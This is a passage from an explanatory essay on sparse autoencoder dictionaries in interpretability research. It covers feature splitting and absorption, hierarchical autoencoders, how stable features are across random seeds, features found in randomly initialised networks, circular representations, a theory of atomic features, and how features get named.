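Dictionary size affects which features appear. When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same activations, one feature of the smaller dictionary may split into several. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "bank" that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". This split is an improvement because the original feature mixed two meanings. In other cases, the new features merely detect particular words.

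Chanin and colleagues (2024) identified a more troublesome effect, feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a specific one has taken over part of its direction. In one example, a feature for words that start with S does not activate on "short", while a feature for the word "short" does.

Doing this lowers the penalty. Suppose the activations for "short" are p + s, where p and s are perpendicular vectors of length 1, p encodes the first letter, and s encodes the rest of the word. With separate features for p and s, each has an activation of 1, and the penalty is 2λ. If the second feature points in the direction of p + s instead, it can reconstruct the vector by itself with an activation of √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. The dictionary still has two features and the reconstruction is still exact, but the first-letter feature no longer activates on "short".

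Absorption is an especially serious problem for anyone trying to infer an ontology from the features. In a dictionary for the harbour network, "fishing boat" might be active for every fishing boat except trawlers, because "trawler" has absorbed it. One might then conclude from the features that trawlers aren't fishing boats, even if the network treats them as fishing boats. To detect such cases, one can train a linear probe for the general concept. Absorption is likely if the probe responds strongly to an input while the general feature is inactive and another active feature points in a similar direction to the probe.

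### Adding a hierarchy

Even without absorption, a dictionary is a vocabulary and not an ontology. It lists features side by side, with no axioms to connect them. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built one relation into the design. Each feature in their main dictionary has a small dictionary of its own, and the reconstruction is

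x̂ = Σⱼ (zⱼdⱼ + rⱼ),

where the sum covers the active main features and rⱼ is the contribution of at most one child of feature j. If "dog" is active, its small dictionary can add a vector for "corgi". If "dog" is off, "corgi" can't be active at all. The design follows the finding of Park and colleagues that language models represent a specific concept as the general concept plus a further vector.

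Muchane and colleagues trained this autoencoder on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2-2B. It reconstructed them better than an ordinary top-k autoencoder with the same number of main features, although its small dictionaries gave it more capacity. It also showed less absorption in a standard first-letter test, and its features depended less on language. For the same sentence in English and French, about 3.8 of the eight most active features were the same, compared with 3.1 for the ordinary autoencoder.

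Child features aren't always kinds of their parent. Under "marriage", the autoencoder had separate features for marriage, engagement and divorce. A feature for the San Francisco Bay Area had a child for Stanford, and one for airports had a child for airport size. An ontology would need different relations for these, because Stanford is located in the Bay Area and size is a property of an airport. The architecture has only the rule that a child requires its parent. That rule is built in, like the wiring in networks designed around a biological ontology, so it isn't evidence of a hierarchy in Gemma. The way training matched children to parents is better evidence, because nobody specified it.

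Other designs, such as Matryoshka autoencoders, encourage some groups of features to be general and others specific, but keep the features in a flat list. They represent relations between features less explicitly, but they also don't require every specific feature to have a parent.

### What depends on the network

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, and different starting weights can produce a substantially different dictionary from the same activations. Barez and colleagues, describing work by Paulo and Belrose (2026), report that often fewer than half of the features recur. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary much more. A feature's number is therefore of limited use as a name, since "Feature 939" refers to an entry in one dictionary and the next training run may not produce an equivalent.

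Training may be only part of the problem. If a network's activations really are sparse sums of certain directions, an algorithm can provably recover those directions when they are close to perpendicular. In large language models, many directions probably overlap too much for this guarantee, so several dictionaries may reconstruct the activations equally well. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that trains the language model and the autoencoder together and forces the directions to be perpendicular. This makes the features easier to recover, but they describe the altered model rather than the original.

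Features can also come from the data. Muchane and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, as evidence that automatic interpretability scores can mislead, particularly for abstract features. Simon and Zou's control helps explain how. The shuffled protein model had no features for Swiss-Prot concepts, but it had hundreds for individual amino acids. Even a network with meaningless weights gives the same amino acid similar activations each time, and an autoencoder can pick these out. A feature for glycine is therefore weak evidence that ESM-2 learned anything, while a feature for a binding site is much stronger evidence. Without the control, researchers could not tell the two cases apart, because both features could have a good name and a high score.

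The design of the autoencoder also matters. Hindupur and colleagues (2025) showed that each design presupposes a certain geometry, and that several standard designs conflict with plausible assumptions about how networks arrange concepts. As a simple example of such an arrangement, Pierucci and colleagues mention language models that place weekdays and months in circles and use the circles to calculate.

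The network that adds on a 12-number dial stores each number as the cosine and sine of an angle. An autoencoder could represent these numbers with four features, for right, left, up and down. The number 1, at 30°, would then need activations of 0.866 and 0.5, for a penalty of 1.37λ. With twelve features, one for each number, every number needs only a single activation of 1, for a penalty of λ. Given enough room in the dictionary, training would favour the twelve features. A reader would see twelve separate concepts, all correctly named, and might miss the circle that makes the addition work. The forum post *weird features in protein llms the gram lens* makes a similar observation about protein models, where the alpha helix, a common coil shape, seems to correspond to a repeating pattern along the sequence rather than to one direction.

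### Features that persist

The strongest reply to these doubts is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who had all also worked on *Position*. They propose that a model's representations are sums of "atomic" features, with at most K of them active for any text. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other dictionary can describe the same vectors as efficiently. A dictionary with fewer features must use at least 2K of them for some texts.

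In the first harbour example, for instance, suppose every photograph activates only one of "nets", "lit windows" and "crane", so K is 1. Someone could remove "crane" and still reconstruct every photograph, but those with a crane would need two features instead of one.

Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than the full set of atoms. Peng and colleagues show that, with the right sparsity, a small dictionary should contain the atoms that are most common in its training data, and a larger one should keep these and add rarer ones. Differences between dictionaries would then be compatible with a single underlying set of features. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features:

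- About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes they compared.
- Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%.
- In hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, the two largest sizes recovered features best at every level. Some general features disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned when it grew further.

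These results make it hard to argue that features are mostly accidents of training. They are consistent with the figures on random seeds, because a small dictionary should contain mainly common features, which are also the most stable. The return of general features suggests that a large enough dictionary may recover both "dog" and "corgi" without a hierarchical design.

But the theorem assumes that the vectors are sparse sums, which the circles give reason to doubt. The experiments also used models that produce one vector per text, so they don't show that features are as stable in the layers of a model that generates text. Nor does persistence show where a feature comes from. The amino acid features of a shuffled protein model might well recur at every size, because the data always contain the same amino acids. Repeating the test on untrained copies of the two models would show how much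 of the 70% remains without training.

Even if atomic features exist, some datasets don't contain enough information to identify them. Peng and colleagues point out that no dictionary can separate two features that always occur together. If every working boat in the photographs lies in front of the orange crane, training won't push an autoencoder to give the boat and the crane separate features. A person with an ontology would still have a word for each.

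### Sparsity, size and names

An autoencoder depends much less on a human ontology than a probe does, because it needs no list of concepts. But its user still has to set the level of detail by choosing a dictionary size, much as the author of an ontology does by choosing terms. A small dictionary for the harbour might contain "boat", while a huge one might contain a feature for *Marta* alone. Reconstruction tends to improve as the dictionary grows, so it gives no obvious reason to stop at a particular size. According to the atomic theory, there is a correct number of features, but nobody knows what it is.

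The sparsity setting adds the assumption that a few separate things are enough to describe each input and that their contributions add up. This is similar to describing a photograph by a short list of facts, such as FishingBoat(p) and Crane(p). Whatever doesn't fit ends up in the reconstruction error, without a feature or a name, and it can be important. Barez and colleagues report a test of a related method on an 18-layer language model, in which researchers replaced part of each layer's computation with reconstructions from features. The altered model's most probable next word matched the original's for only about half of the prompts.

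Naming the features reintroduces human vocabulary most directly. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) extracts features from CLIP without labels and then chooses names for them from a large fixed vocabulary. Language models can write longer and more flexible descriptions, but they too draw on existing terms. In Simon and Zou's study, Claude based its descriptions partly on Swiss-Prot's information about the proteins. Claude could describe a motif new to biologists only by combining terms they already use.
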